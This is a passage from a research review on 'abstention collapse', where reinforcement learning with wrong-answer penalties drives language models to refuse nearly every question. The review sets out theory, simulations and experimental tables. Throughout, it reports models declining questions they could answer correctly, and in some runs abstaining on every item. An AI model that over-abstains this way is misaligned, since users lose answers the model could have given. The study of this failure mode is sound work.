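Che and colleagues checked the prediction with a four-parameter gate that chose between answering and abstaining. The gate used a signal from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the researchers had generated and graded the answers in advance. When answers were rare, training gave the gate the same push whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1, 4 or 9. Raising the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate below which this happened by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4. The test supports the formula,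 but the gate is far simpler than a full language model.

None of this changes the threshold in the experiments by Wei, Gao, Pan and their colleagues, because their three-way rewards already use a penalty of 1. The division also does not explain why Che and colleagues' full language model stopped answering easy questions, because they trained it with a method that subtracts an average but does not divide by the spread.

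### Why resampling does not repair a collapse

If a model learns nothing from groups of identical abstentions, one apparent remedy is to discard them. The training method DAPO drops every group whose rewards are all equal and samples new ones until the batch is full, so each update uses only groups that provide a training signal.

Che and colleagues prove that discarding these groups and resampling does not change where the rewards push the model, on average, for a given number of sampled responses. The discarded groups contributed zero, so removing them cannot alter the total. Suppose the model abstains 99.9% of the time and each group has eight responses. Only about one group in 125 contains an attempt, so resampling makes each update about 125 times as large but also needs about 125 times as many responses. If the rewards push the model toward silence without resampling, they still do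 with it, and the model gets there in fewer updates.

Resampling can also weaken the KL anchor, which acts once per update. In this example there are about 125 times fewer updates for the same number of responses, so the anchor has that many fewer chances to pull the model back. (DAPO as published has no KL anchor, so it has nothing to weaken.)

The proof covers only filters that discard groups with no signal. A filter that also removed hard questions with mixed results would change the average push and could therefore change the outcome. Che and colleagues confirmed their result by exact calculation but could not test it on Qwen's answers because, from the first step, so many groups had identical rewards that the sampling budget ran out before a batch was full. They conclude that a fix must change either the score or the way training computes the advantage.

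## Why can training end in refusal of nearly every question?

A model can stop answering easy questions because training on hard ones lowers its general tendency to answer. Che and colleagues developed this idea into a mathematical theory of abstention collapse. The theory doesn't depend on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it can also explain why their language model stopped answering in runs without that division.

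Suppose the wrong-answer penalty is 4, which sets the answer threshold at 80%. The model has a 95% chance of being right on the easy half of the training questions and a 20% chance on the hard half. An attempt then averages 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 points on an easy question and 0.2 − 0.8 × 4 = −3 points on a hard one.

| Policy | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.125 |
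| Abstain on everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy half | 0.375 |

The last policy is clearly the best, but training can fail to reach it because it makes small changes to the model it already has. If a model can't tell easy questions from hard ones and has a single tendency to answer, strengthening that tendency slightly would add attempts at both kinds. Those attempts lose 1.125 points on average, so training weakens the tendency. The easy questions push it up, but the hard ones push it down four times as hard, so the model ends up answering neither kind.

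Real models can partly tell easy questions from hard ones, so the outcome depends on how much an update on a hard question carries over to easy ones. In the example, the model becomes less likely to answer easy questions if more than a quarter of the effect carries over, because a quarter of 3 points cancels the 0.75 points easy questions earn.

Bottman and Oblomkov measured a similar carry-over by comparing gradients in four small fine-tuned models. An update on one class of problem moved the model's verdict on a second class about as much (0.89 to 1.03 times) as an update on the second class itself. However, these models were choosing between verdicts such as "correct" and "buggy", and the carry-over may be weaker when the choice is between answering and abstaining.

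The answer rate on easy questions can recover after falling. Once the model has nearly stopped attempting hard questions, they produce few graded attempts and have little effect on training. If the model still answers some easy questions by then, training on those attempts can raise its answer rate again.

### Why the anchor does not stop the fall

A KL anchor is supposed to prevent this kind of drift by pulling the model back toward its starting behavior. To see why it can fail, write the probability of answering as

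σ(*v*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*v*))

where *v* is the log-odds of answering, the quantity that training adjusts. A value of 2 means the model answers 88% of the time, 0 means 50%, and −7 means about 0.1%.

A small change in *v* alters the answer probability in proportion to the slope of this curve, σ′(*v*) = σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)). The slope is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The reward therefore pushes on *v* with a force of

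σ′(*v*) × (average score for answering)

This force weakens as answers become rare, because the model learns about answering only when it attempts an answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, as any one outcome approaches certainty in a language model, the reward gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the other outcomes.

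What Che and colleagues add is that the anchor fades too. If the model started at *v*₀ and the anchor has strength β, it pulls back with a force of

β × σ′(*v*) × (*v*₀ − *v*)

The last factor grows as the model drifts, but the slope shrinks much faster. The table shows both forces for a single probability of answering that starts at 88%, with the anchor strength of 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used.

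| Answer rate | Downward push from the reward | Upward pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.118 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.281 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.101 | 0.015 |
| 1% | 0.011 | 0.0026 |
| 0.1% | 0.0011 | 0.0004 |

The anchor strengthens relative to the reward, but slowly. Both forces contain the same slope, so they balance only when β(*v*₀ − *v*) equals 1.125, at an answer rate of about five in a trillion.

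The anchor's total penalty for never answering is also small. If a model that started out answering 88% of the time stops answering entirely, its KL divergence from the starting model is about 2.1, which subtracts 0.085 points per question at this anchor strength (β). The starting model loses 0.99 points per question by answering so often, so never answering scores better even after this penalty. β would have to exceed 0.47 to reverse that, and Che and colleagues put typical values between 0.001 and 0.05.

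This weakness comes from the direction in which developers usually measure KL divergence. The usual direction penalizes the model for producing outputs that its starting version rarely produced. The other direction penalizes it for no longer producing outputs that used to be common, so the penalty grows without limit as answers disappear. Che and colleagues show that the pull of this second penalty does not fade and keeps the answer rate above a floor roughly proportional to β. An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varying its outputs, has a pull that fades in the same way as the usual penalty's. Arora and colleagues found that such bonuses did not improve performance in a maze task where training had led to a similar collapse.

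The anchor can even slightly favor abstaining. It penalizes changes in the content of answers only when the model answers, so if training has changed the model's answers but not its refusals, abstaining avoids the penalty. This effect was negligible in Che and colleagues' simulation.

### The three conditions for collapse

Che and colleagues show that three conditions are necessary for collapse in the kind of model they analyze.

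Answering every question loses points on average when the model's average chance of being right is below the answer threshold. In the example, the average is 57.5% and the threshold is 80%. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 1 point, answering the same questions would earn an average of 0.15 points each, so training would push the model toward answering questions in general.

Training sets of hard factual questions can easily meet this condition. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark that deducts one point for a wrong answer. At its launch, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero. Wei and colleagues' model had retrieved documents, so it may not have met the condition, and it did not collapse.

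A penalty high enough to make answering everything lose points isn't enough by itself to make a model refuse nearly every question. In one set of simulations, the model had a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, so answering everything lost points at any penalty above about 1.2. Yet at every penalty up to 3.5, the model was answering at least some questions almost from the start.

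**The questions share a bounded readout.** A readout is the internal signal that the model uses to decide whether to answer. Che and colleagues represent the decision as

*v* = *c*₀ + *c*₄ × φ

where φ is a score between 0 and 1 that differs from question to question. The term *c*₀ is the same for every question, so hard questions can drag easy ones down through it. The model can separate the two kinds by changing *c*₄, but because φ is bounded, the gap in *v* between any two questions can never exceed the size of *c*₄. That size grows only with the logarithm of training time, since the gradient that changes it is fading as well.

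With an unbounded readout, the signal for some questions can be strong enough to keep the model answering them. In the simulations, such a model escaped the collapse and reached the best possible score.

Giving each question its own *v*, starting at 2, would also prevent collapse. With β at 0.04 again, easy questions settle where 0.75 = 0.04 × (*v* − 2), at *v* = 20.75, and the model practically always answers them. Hard questions settle at *v* = −73, and it practically never answers them. The slope still slows learning when answers are rare, but each question's *v* now moves in the right direction. A language model can't work this way, because it uses the same weights for all questions and must handle questions it has never seen.

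The model either answers a question or abstains, and if it always abstains, it receives no information about which questions it could have answered correctly. Training that requires an answer and a confidence estimate for every question avoids this problem.

### Why the reward curve looks healthy

A developer watching the average reward could mistake the collapse for progress. Return to the single tendency to answer, leave out the anchor, and let *L* be the average number of points lost per question. At first *L* is 0.99. It equals 1.125 × σ(*v*), and *v* falls at a rate of 1.125 × σ′(*v*), so

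d*L*/d*t* = −(1.125 × σ′(*v*))²

Once the model rarely answers, σ′(*v*) is almost equal to σ(*v*), and the right-hand side becomes −*L*². The solution approaches *L* = 1/*t*, where *t* is training time. After ten times as much training, the model answers a tenth as often, so the loss is a tenth as large.

| Training time | Questions answered | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | −0.99 |
| 10 | 50% | −0.56 |
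| 100 | 1.1% | −0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | −0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.009% | −0.0001 |

(Training time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so one unit may take many steps.)

The average reward rises throughout training and levels off at zero, the score for refusing every question. Answering only the easy half would earn 0.375 points. Because the plateau can look like convergence, a reward curve that flattens near zero is a reason to check coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

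Che and colleagues prove a similar law for the bounded readout, under further technical conditions. The loss shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by *t*, and at most log² *t* times faster. This holds until shortly before the average reward turns positive. The average can turn positive because the readout keeps improving, which shifts the few remaining answers toward easy questions until their rewards exceed their penalties.

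That can take a very long time. In a simulation with a penalty of 4.5, the average reward crossed zero at a training time of about 11,500. Varying the anchor strength from 0.0001 to 0.001 changed that time by only about 3%. If the model were deployed to take whichever option was more likely, answering or abstaining, it would have answered nothing until a training time between 30,000 and 50,000, because its probability of answering was below 50% on every question. When the researchers weakened or strengthened the signal that separates easy from hard questions, the model still answered nothing at a training time of 10 million.

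The model also learns little about the questions while it abstains. In a version of the simulation where it could improve its answers, its average chance of being right had to rise by 27 percentage points before answering every question would earn a positive average reward. It had risen by only half a point by the time the average reward reached zero.

### The collapse in language models

The theorems cover a four-parameter decision rule and some extensions of it. They don't cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same weights to decide whether to answer and to write the answer. The experiments on Qwen2.5 therefore test whether training also leads such a model to refuse nearly every question.

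Che and colleagues trained on mostly hard questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a similar collection, and these questions met the first condition. A manual check showed that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong. Even after correcting for this, the model's average chance of being right was about 46%, far below the 82% threshold, so answering everything would lose about 2 points per question.

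The model's first output token meant either answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly instead of estimating it from samples.

In all three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering on the 500 easy test questions fell below 0.01 by step 10 and below 0.00002 by step 8,000. Lost knowledge doesn't explain the initial fall, because forced-answer tests at step 10 showed that 486 to 498 of the 500 questions, depending on the run, were still above the answer threshold.

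The gradients were consistent with the theory. On a fixed batch of questions at the end of training, the reward gradient was exactly zero in every run, as one would expect if the batch contained no attempts, and the anchor's gradient had a magnitude below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The average reward rose early in two of the three runs, as predicted. In the third, the model collapsed before the measurement period ended. The full-model runs do not test the 1/*t* rate, but the researchers checked the theory's upper bound on the loss using the four-parameter rule with real questions and graded answers. The loss stayed within that bound in every run.

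The control runs used the same random numbers but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The model kept answering easy questions, and the reward gradient on the fixed batch still had a magnitude of 108 at the final step.

This identifies the rewards on hard questions as the cause, but it can't show that the bounded readout was necessary, because removing those rewards also removes the first condition. Only the easy questions then have a reward signal, and answering them earns points.

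#### A larger model that recovered

Che and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 once. This model was already cautious before training. When allowed to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without that option. Training still drove its median answer probability on easy questions close to zero by step 10, and it stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps.

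The model started answering again between steps 6,310 and 7,943. By the end, its median answer probability was back to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still abstained on a substantial share of the easy questions. In the matching control run, the median rose from 0.555 to 0.930 within ten steps and then to 1.000.

The late recovery fits the theory, which predicts a long but temporary plateau. We can't tell from a single run whether the larger model recovered because of its size, and none of the smaller models recovered within 8,000 steps. Whether the collapse is temporary may not matter much in practice, because Bottman and Oblomkov's training runs lasted 30 to 200 steps, thousands of steps too short to reach such a recovery.

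### Does it happen under more ordinary conditions?

In their language-model runs, Che and colleagues used one model family, short factual questions and a training mixture designed to produce the effect. They did not test free-form refusals, where a model can abstain at any point in its response. Other experiments address some of these limitations, but none measured whether the reward and the anchor faded together.

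Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, without adding hard ones. The model could work through each problem before writing either a number or "I don't know" on the last line. It was right 70% of the time at the start, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 2.34.

At four times that penalty, the model abstained on at least 99% of test problems after 100 steps in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The model may have had a success rate below the 90% threshold on some of these and solved them eight times by luck, but probably not on all of them. The collapse can therefore happen without a special first token or a specially constructed mixture of questions.

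At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model still answered 94% of problems. Answering everything would at first have lost points at this penalty too, because the model needed 75% accuracy to break even. But within 40 steps, its accuracy on the training problems it attempted rose above 75%, so answering began to gain points. At the harsher penalty, accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before the model stopped attempting problems. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improving at the task and giving up on it.

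*Honesty over Accuracy* reports both outcomes for Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote out its reasoning on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it nearly stopped answering easy puzzles but then recovered on them. Yet the first condition probably held in both cases, since a model trained on the same puzzles without a penalty would average about −2.4 points at a penalty of 20 and about −0.8 at a penalty of 10. The researchers interpret the temporary collapse as the model learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the model learned this before it stopped answering altogether, but nobody has tested that explanation on these puzzles.

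The maze experiment by Arora and colleagues shows that training can end in constant abstention even without a large penalty. They trained a small neural network that could earn 1 point for reaching a goal or 0.4 points for retreating to a safe square that was easy to reach. It got 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. This is equivalent to a wrong-answer penalty of about 0.67 when a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. The network soon retreated every time, both with GRPO and with RLOO, a method that subtracts an average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

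The researchers then varied the reward for retreating under RLOO. At 0.1, the network stopped retreating, and at 0.2, it kept solving some mazes but soon stopped improving. At 0.3 and above, it always retreated. They report that useful behavior was possible when the reward for retreating was below the network's success rate, which matches the first condition. The outcome depends on how the penalty compares with the model's ability on the training tasks, so a mild penalty can cause collapse if the tasks are hard enough.

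Arora and colleagues also found that RLOO could train a language model to abstain on every math problem. Outside the Qwen family, the clearest example is still Gao and colleagues' Llama model, though GRPO's group comparison may have caused that collapse without a fading anchor.

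## How much correct answering has been lost in experiments?

The measured losses range from none to nearly all correct answers, and they depend on what the trained model is compared with. A model trained with the three-way reward can give more correct answers than it did before training, but fewer than it would have given after the same training with a two-way reward.

A model trained with the two-way reward answers almost everything, so comparing it with the three-way model gives a rough estimate of how many correct answers are lost to abstention. Suppose that, per 100 questions, the three-way model gives 10 fewer correct answers and abstains 40 more times. The two-way model then got about a quarter of those 40 questions right. With a wrong-answer penalty of 1, the answer threshold is 50%, so the extra abstentions raised the score on average. If the two-way model had gotten 60% right, the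 abstentions would have lowered the score. This estimate assumes that both models do equally well on the questions they both attempt, so it is weaker evidence than a forced-answer test.

### A case where correct answers increased

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each. They ran the experiment with and without the pages, using a penalty of 1. The table gives the percentages of test questions that each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and abstained on, in that order.

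| Model | Before training | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 |
| Qwen, with documents | 49.0 / 38.4 / 12.6 | 53.7 / 45.3 / 1.0 | 50.4 / 17.3 / 32.3 |
| Llama, no documents | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 | 42.8 / 57.2 / 0.0 | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 |
| Qwen, no documents | 30.6 / 48.1 / 21.3 | 35.3 / 64.5 / 0.2 | 24.9 / 8.7 / 66.4 |

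With documents, three-way training cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half and added 7.8 correct answers per 100 questions, while two-way training added 11.5. The three-way model gave 3.7 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than the two-way model, but also 20.1 fewer wrong ones. By the estimate above, the two-way model was right on about 16% of the extra questions that the three-way model skipped. In the other rows, the figure is 9% to 16%, far below the 50% threshold.

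When answering without documents, both models gave fewer correct answers after training than before. Qwen gave 5.7 fewer correct answers per 100 questions, a drop of nearly a fifth.

The models lost more correct answers on some benchmarks they had not trained on. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Llama with documents answered 52.3% of questions correctly and 14.9% incorrectly, and abstained on 32.8%. The two-way model answered 62.9% correctly and 37.0% incorrectly, which implies that it got about 32% of the extra questions the first model skipped right.

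A very high abstention rate does not always indicate over-abstention. On MuSiQue, a harder benchmark of the same kind, Qwen, given no documents, abstained on 91.1% of questions after three-way training and answered 3.6% correctly and 5.3% incorrectly. The two-way model answered nearly all the questions but got 84.8% wrong and 13.2% right, so most of the abstentions replaced errors.

Model size may also matter. On CRAG with documents, Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers fell from 45.1% to 38.1%, while wrong answers fell from 45.4% to 16.2% and abstentions rose from 9.5% to 45.7%. The 32-billion-parameter version's correct answers rose from 56.2% to 58.2%, with wrong answers falling from 27.1% to 18.2% and abstentions rising from 16.7% to 23.6%.

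Wei and colleagues argue that their model abstains more because it has become better at recognizing the limits of its knowledge, not because it is overly conservative. Part of their evidence is a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. The three-way model abstained on 84.5% of these and got 15.5% wrong, while the two-way model got nearly all of them wrong. This shows that the three-way model abstains where it should, but not whether it also abstains on questions it could answer.

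Their results on comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, are more informative. These questions encourage guessing because they include the possible answers. Three-way training raised correct answers on them from 49.5% to 68.9%, while wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5% and abstentions rose from 10.7% to 14.6%. Greater caution alone would not explain the gain of 19 correct answers per 100 questions.

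### The same reward on NaturalQuestions

Gao and colleagues used the same two models and the same reward, but trained on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions and provided no documents. After three-way training, Llama gave 21.4 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than after two-way training. Qwen lost more of the correct answers it gave before training. It was initially correct on 23.0% of questions, wrong on 44.5% and abstained on 32.5%. After three-way training, it was correct on 11.9%.

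The researchers also tested the trained models on TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The table again shows the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and its last column estimates the two-way model's accuracy on the extra questions that the three-way model skipped.

| Test | Model | Two-way reward | Three-way reward | Estimate |
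|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | Llama | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 40% |
| NaturalQuestions | Qwen | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 | 30% |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 76.8 / 23.2 / 0 | 61.4 / 6.3 / 32.3 | 48% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 64.2 / 35.8 / 0 | 39.2 / 8.6 / 52.2 | 48% |
| BioASQ | Llama | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | 47% |
| BioASQ | Qwen | 60.7 / 39.3 / 0 | 25.2 / 7.0 / 67.8 | 52% |
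| ARC-Challenge | Llama | 82.4 / 17.6 / 0 | 71.9 / 10.0 / 18.1 | 58% |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen | 87.6 / 12.4 / 0 | 83.6 / 8.2 / 8.2 | 49% |

These estimates are much higher than those for Wei and colleagues' models on CRAG. An average of 48% is just under the threshold, but the rates for individual questions probably vary widely. The models most likely skipped some questions that the two-way model almost never gets right and others that it usually gets right.

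In two rows, the estimate is above 50%, so the three-way model scored lower than the two-way model under the reward the three-way model was trained on. On BioASQ, Qwen averaged 18.2 points per 100 questions with three-way training and 21.4 with two-way training. On ARC-Challenge, Llama averaged 61.9 and 64.8, respectively. The models had not trained on these questions, so the reward could not have corrected their excess caution there.

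Part of the gap between the two rewards comes from ability that the three-way model never gained, rather than from withholding answers it already had. Comparing the three-way model with the untrained one helps separate these two causes. On ARC-Challenge, the untrained Llama model was correct on 81.7% of questions, wrong on 18.0% and abstained on 0.3%, so it scored 63.7 points, more than it did after three-way training. Qwen's score also fell after three-way training, from 40.8 to 38.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its correct answers fell from 67.5% to 61.5% and its wrong answers from 26.7% to 22.9%, while its abstentions rose from 5.8% to 15.6%. In these cases, the models abstained on questions where, on average, they would have scored higher by answering as they had before training.

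Not every test showed a loss. On GSM8K, Llama went from 83.7% correct, 15.8% wrong and 0.5% abstained to 85.5%, 11.5% and 3.0%.

The grading also affects these figures, because Gao and colleagues count any response that contains a phrase such as "I don't know" as an abstention. One response correctly described a library database as an index of articles in its field, then added that the model did not know the specific type. They counted it as an abstention even though it contained most of the answer.

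### Does starting accuracy explain the disagreement?

One possible explanation is that the models in the two studies differed in how often they were right before training. This is an inference from the published figures, and neither group tested it. Che and colleagues' first condition for collapse is that answering everything loses points. At a penalty of 1, this happens only if the model gets fewer than half of its training questions right.

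Gao and colleagues report that Llama initially answered about 40% of their training questions correctly, so their run met the condition. Wei and colleagues do not report this figure, but their test results can substitute for it. The table orders the six runs by the share of attempts that were correct on the test questions before training.

| Run | Attempts correct before training | Abstained after three-way training |
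|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CRAG with documents | 56% | 32.3% |
| Llama, CRAG with documents | 53% | 24.0% |
| Llama, CRAG without documents | 47% | 45.0% |
| Llama, NaturalQuestions | 41% | 53.6% |
| Qwen, CRAG without documents | 39% | 66.4% |
| Qwen, NaturalQuestions | 34% | 83.0% |

The two runs that started above 50% ended with the fewest abstentions, as the explanation predicts. But a model that knows less should abstain more, so well-judged abstention would produce much the same ordering.

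All four models below the 50% line still answered some questions, so the line also doesn't separate runs that collapsed from runs that didn't. This fits the theory, in which being below the line is necessary for collapse but not sufficient. Other training details also matter, including batch size in Gao and colleagues' runs.

Starting accuracy explains even less about how often the extra abstentions replaced correct answers. Without documents, Wei and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models started at 47% and 39% accuracy, and Gao and colleagues' Llama model started between them, at 41%. Yet estimated accuracy on the extra skipped questions was 9% for Wei and colleagues' Llama model, 16% for their Qwen model, and 40% for Gao and colleagues' model.

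The two groups' training setups suggest other explanations. Wei and colleagues asked their models to reason step by step and allowed up to 2,048 tokens per response. For factual questions, Gao and colleagues trained without written reasoning and capped responses at 64 tokens. Reasoning may help a model judge whether it knows the answer before it decides to abstain, though nobody has tested this by changing only the response format.

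The models also differed in how much they could learn. Two-way training on NaturalQuestions gave Gao and colleagues' Llama model 17.6 more correct answers per 100 questions, while two-way training on CRAG without documents gave Wei and colleagues' model only 2.7 more. A model that stops attempting questions early in training loses fewer correct answers if attempting them would have taught it little.

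Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern on the same benchmark, NaturalQuestions, when they tested their CRAG-trained Llama model without documents. Three-way training left correct answers almost unchanged, at 43.8% compared with 43.9% before, while wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9% and abstentions rose from 6.9% to 25.3%. The two-way model was correct on 47.4%, compared with the 56.3% that Gao and colleagues got by training on NaturalQuestions itself.

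The best evidence for the starting-accuracy explanation comes from an experiment in which Wei and colleagues trained a model with a simple rule-based grader instead of the language model they normally used to judge whether answers were correct. The trained model abstained on 96.4% of CRAG questions, got 3.6% wrong, and answered essentially none correctly.

A simple rule can reject a correct answer because of its wording. One CRAG question asks how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The reference answer is a full sentence saying that she has never won it but has been nominated twice, and the model answered "0". The language-model grader accepted this, but a text-matching rule would reject it. A grader that rejects many correct answers lowers the model's measured success rate, possibly to well below 50%, even though the model's knowledge is unchanged. Wei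 and colleagues don't report how many answers the rule accepted before training, so the size of the drop is unknown.

### What larger penalties cost

All the runs so far used a penalty of 1. Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining, which moves the threshold the same way changing the penalty does. The table shows their results for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
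|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removed 1.1 correct answers and 7.5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Raising it again to 0.5 removed 6.1 correct answers but only 3.6 wrong ones. Each further increase in caution loses more correct answers for every wrong one avoided, because the model has already stopped answering the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

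#### Logic puzzles

*Honesty over Accuracy* covers a wider range of penalties. In its logic puzzles, every inhabitant of an island either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model must work out who lies. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven inhabitants, about a third of them hard.

With no penalty, the model solved about 84% of puzzles, got nearly all the rest wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5%, got 3.0% wrong and abstained on 19.5%. With a penalty of 10, it solved about two thirds, got less than 1% wrong and abstained on about a third.

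The model with a penalty of 10 nearly stopped answering easy puzzles and then recovered. Throughout this recovery, it still abstained on more than 95% of hard puzzles.

The model trained with a penalty of 20 collapsed to abstaining on every puzzle, which was a failure even under its own reward. Always abstaining scores zero, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 would average 0.559 points per puzzle if each wrong answer lost 20 points. The same base model could therefore learn a much better policy from the same puzzles.

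The model with a penalty of 10 abstained with good reason on some puzzles and without it on others. It never attempted two puzzles that the model with no penalty solved 86% and 88% of the time. That was the right decision under its reward, because the threshold for answering was 91%. But it also abstained about 70% of the time on two other puzzles that the model with no penalty always solved, and it was right whenever it did answer them. These are among the most extreme cases in the study, so they don't indicate how common unjustified abstention was.

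In one of these attempts, the model assumed that an inhabitant was truthful, reached a contradiction and correctly rejected the assumption. It then began to test the alternative but stopped, citing the time it had spent and the puzzle's complexity. The unpenalized model reasoned the same way but continued and solved the puzzle.

The setup encouraged this kind of early stopping. Responses could not exceed 4,096 tokens, and the instructions told the model to write "I don't know" if it could not reach a clear answer within 4,000. A response that ran over the limit received 1.5 times the wrong-answer penalty. In 59% of the 44 abstentions the researchers examined, the model cited time or effort. Before training, about 90% of responses to hard puzzles hit the limit, so for many of those puzzles giving up early may have been better than continuing.

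Asking again recovered many of the lost correct answers. When the model with a penalty of 1 abstained, the researchers repeated the question, up to 64 attempts in total. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, wrong answers rose from 3.0% to 7.0%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About 79% of the added answers were correct, well above the 50% threshold. This shows that the model could solve most of the puzzles it had skipped, though it was not quite a forced-answer test, because the model could choose which attempts to answer.

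#### Mathematics

The same researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition-style problems. For each penalized model, they collected the problems on which it abstained in at least half of 16 attempts. The last column shows how often the model trained with no penalty solved those problems.

| Penalty | Answer threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Unpenalized model's accuracy on abstained problems |
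|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 75.2% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced correct answers by less than one per 100 problems. A penalty of 10 cut errors by about three quarters but reduced correct answers by 25.6 per 100 problems.

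In every row, the unpenalized model's accuracy on the skipped problems is below the answer threshold, so on average the abstentions were justified under the reward. But the reward may be stricter than users need. A penalty of 10 is better than a penalty of 5 only if avoiding one wrong answer is worth giving up about 7.6 correct ones.

These measurements provide a check on the rough estimates for the factual-question experiments. The same method applied to MATH gives 75% at a penalty of 10, which matches the measured value, but only 14% at a penalty of 1, where the measured value is 34%. The method probably underestimates the loss when training also turns some wrong answers into correct ones, because those gains offset part of it. Wei and colleagues' models may therefore have skipped more answerable questions than the estimated 9% to 16%.

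#### Medical questions

The losses were much larger on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. After a short warm-up in the response format, Qwen3-1.7B got 48.0% right. The researchers then trained it with different penalties.

| Penalty | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% |

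Low starting accuracy also did not lead to collapse when the penalty was 1. The model started just below the 50% accuracy needed to break even, but it still answered more than half of the questions after training.

On the questions that the penalized models skipped, the unpenalized model's accuracy was 37.6%, 43.6% and 47.6% for penalties of 1, 2 and 5, always below the threshold for answering. But the unpenalized model was right on almost half of the questions that the model with a penalty of 5 skipped.

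At a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 99.6% of questions. Unlike the total abstention on logic puzzles, this may have lost few points under the reward. Answering raised the expected reward only if the model had more than a 91% chance of being right, and even the model with a penalty of 5 was right on only 87% of the few questions it attempted.

### Training on "I don't know" as the answer

Supervised fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels can also teach a model to over-abstain, even without any penalty for wrong answers. R-Tuning, a 2024 method, first tests what the model knows to decide which questions get this label. In Wei and colleagues' version, the model answered each training question 256 times, and the question got the label only if every answer was wrong.

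Gao and colleagues compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the original answers. The table again shows correct, wrong and abstained shares.

| Test | Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | Llama | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 40.0 / 60.0 / 0 | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8 |
| NaturalQuestions | Qwen | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 | 30.1 / 69.9 / 0 | 9.3 / 3.3 / 87.4 |
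| ARC-Challenge | Llama | 81.7 / 18.0 / 0.3 | 77.6 / 22.4 / 0 | 10.3 / 1.9 / 87.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen | 88.0 / 11.1 / 0.9 | 87.0 / 13.0 / 0 | 52.6 / 2.4 / 45.0 |

On NaturalQuestions, which supplied the training examples, most of the extra abstentions replaced errors. But on ARC-Challenge, the ordinarily fine-tuned models would have correctly answered about three quarters of the skipped questions. Lost knowledge probably does not explain these abstentions, because ordinary fine-tuning left most of the models' ability on ARC-Challenge intact.

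When carried over to ARC-Challenge, three-way training led the same Llama model to abstain on 18.1% of questions, compared with 87.8% after R-Tuning.

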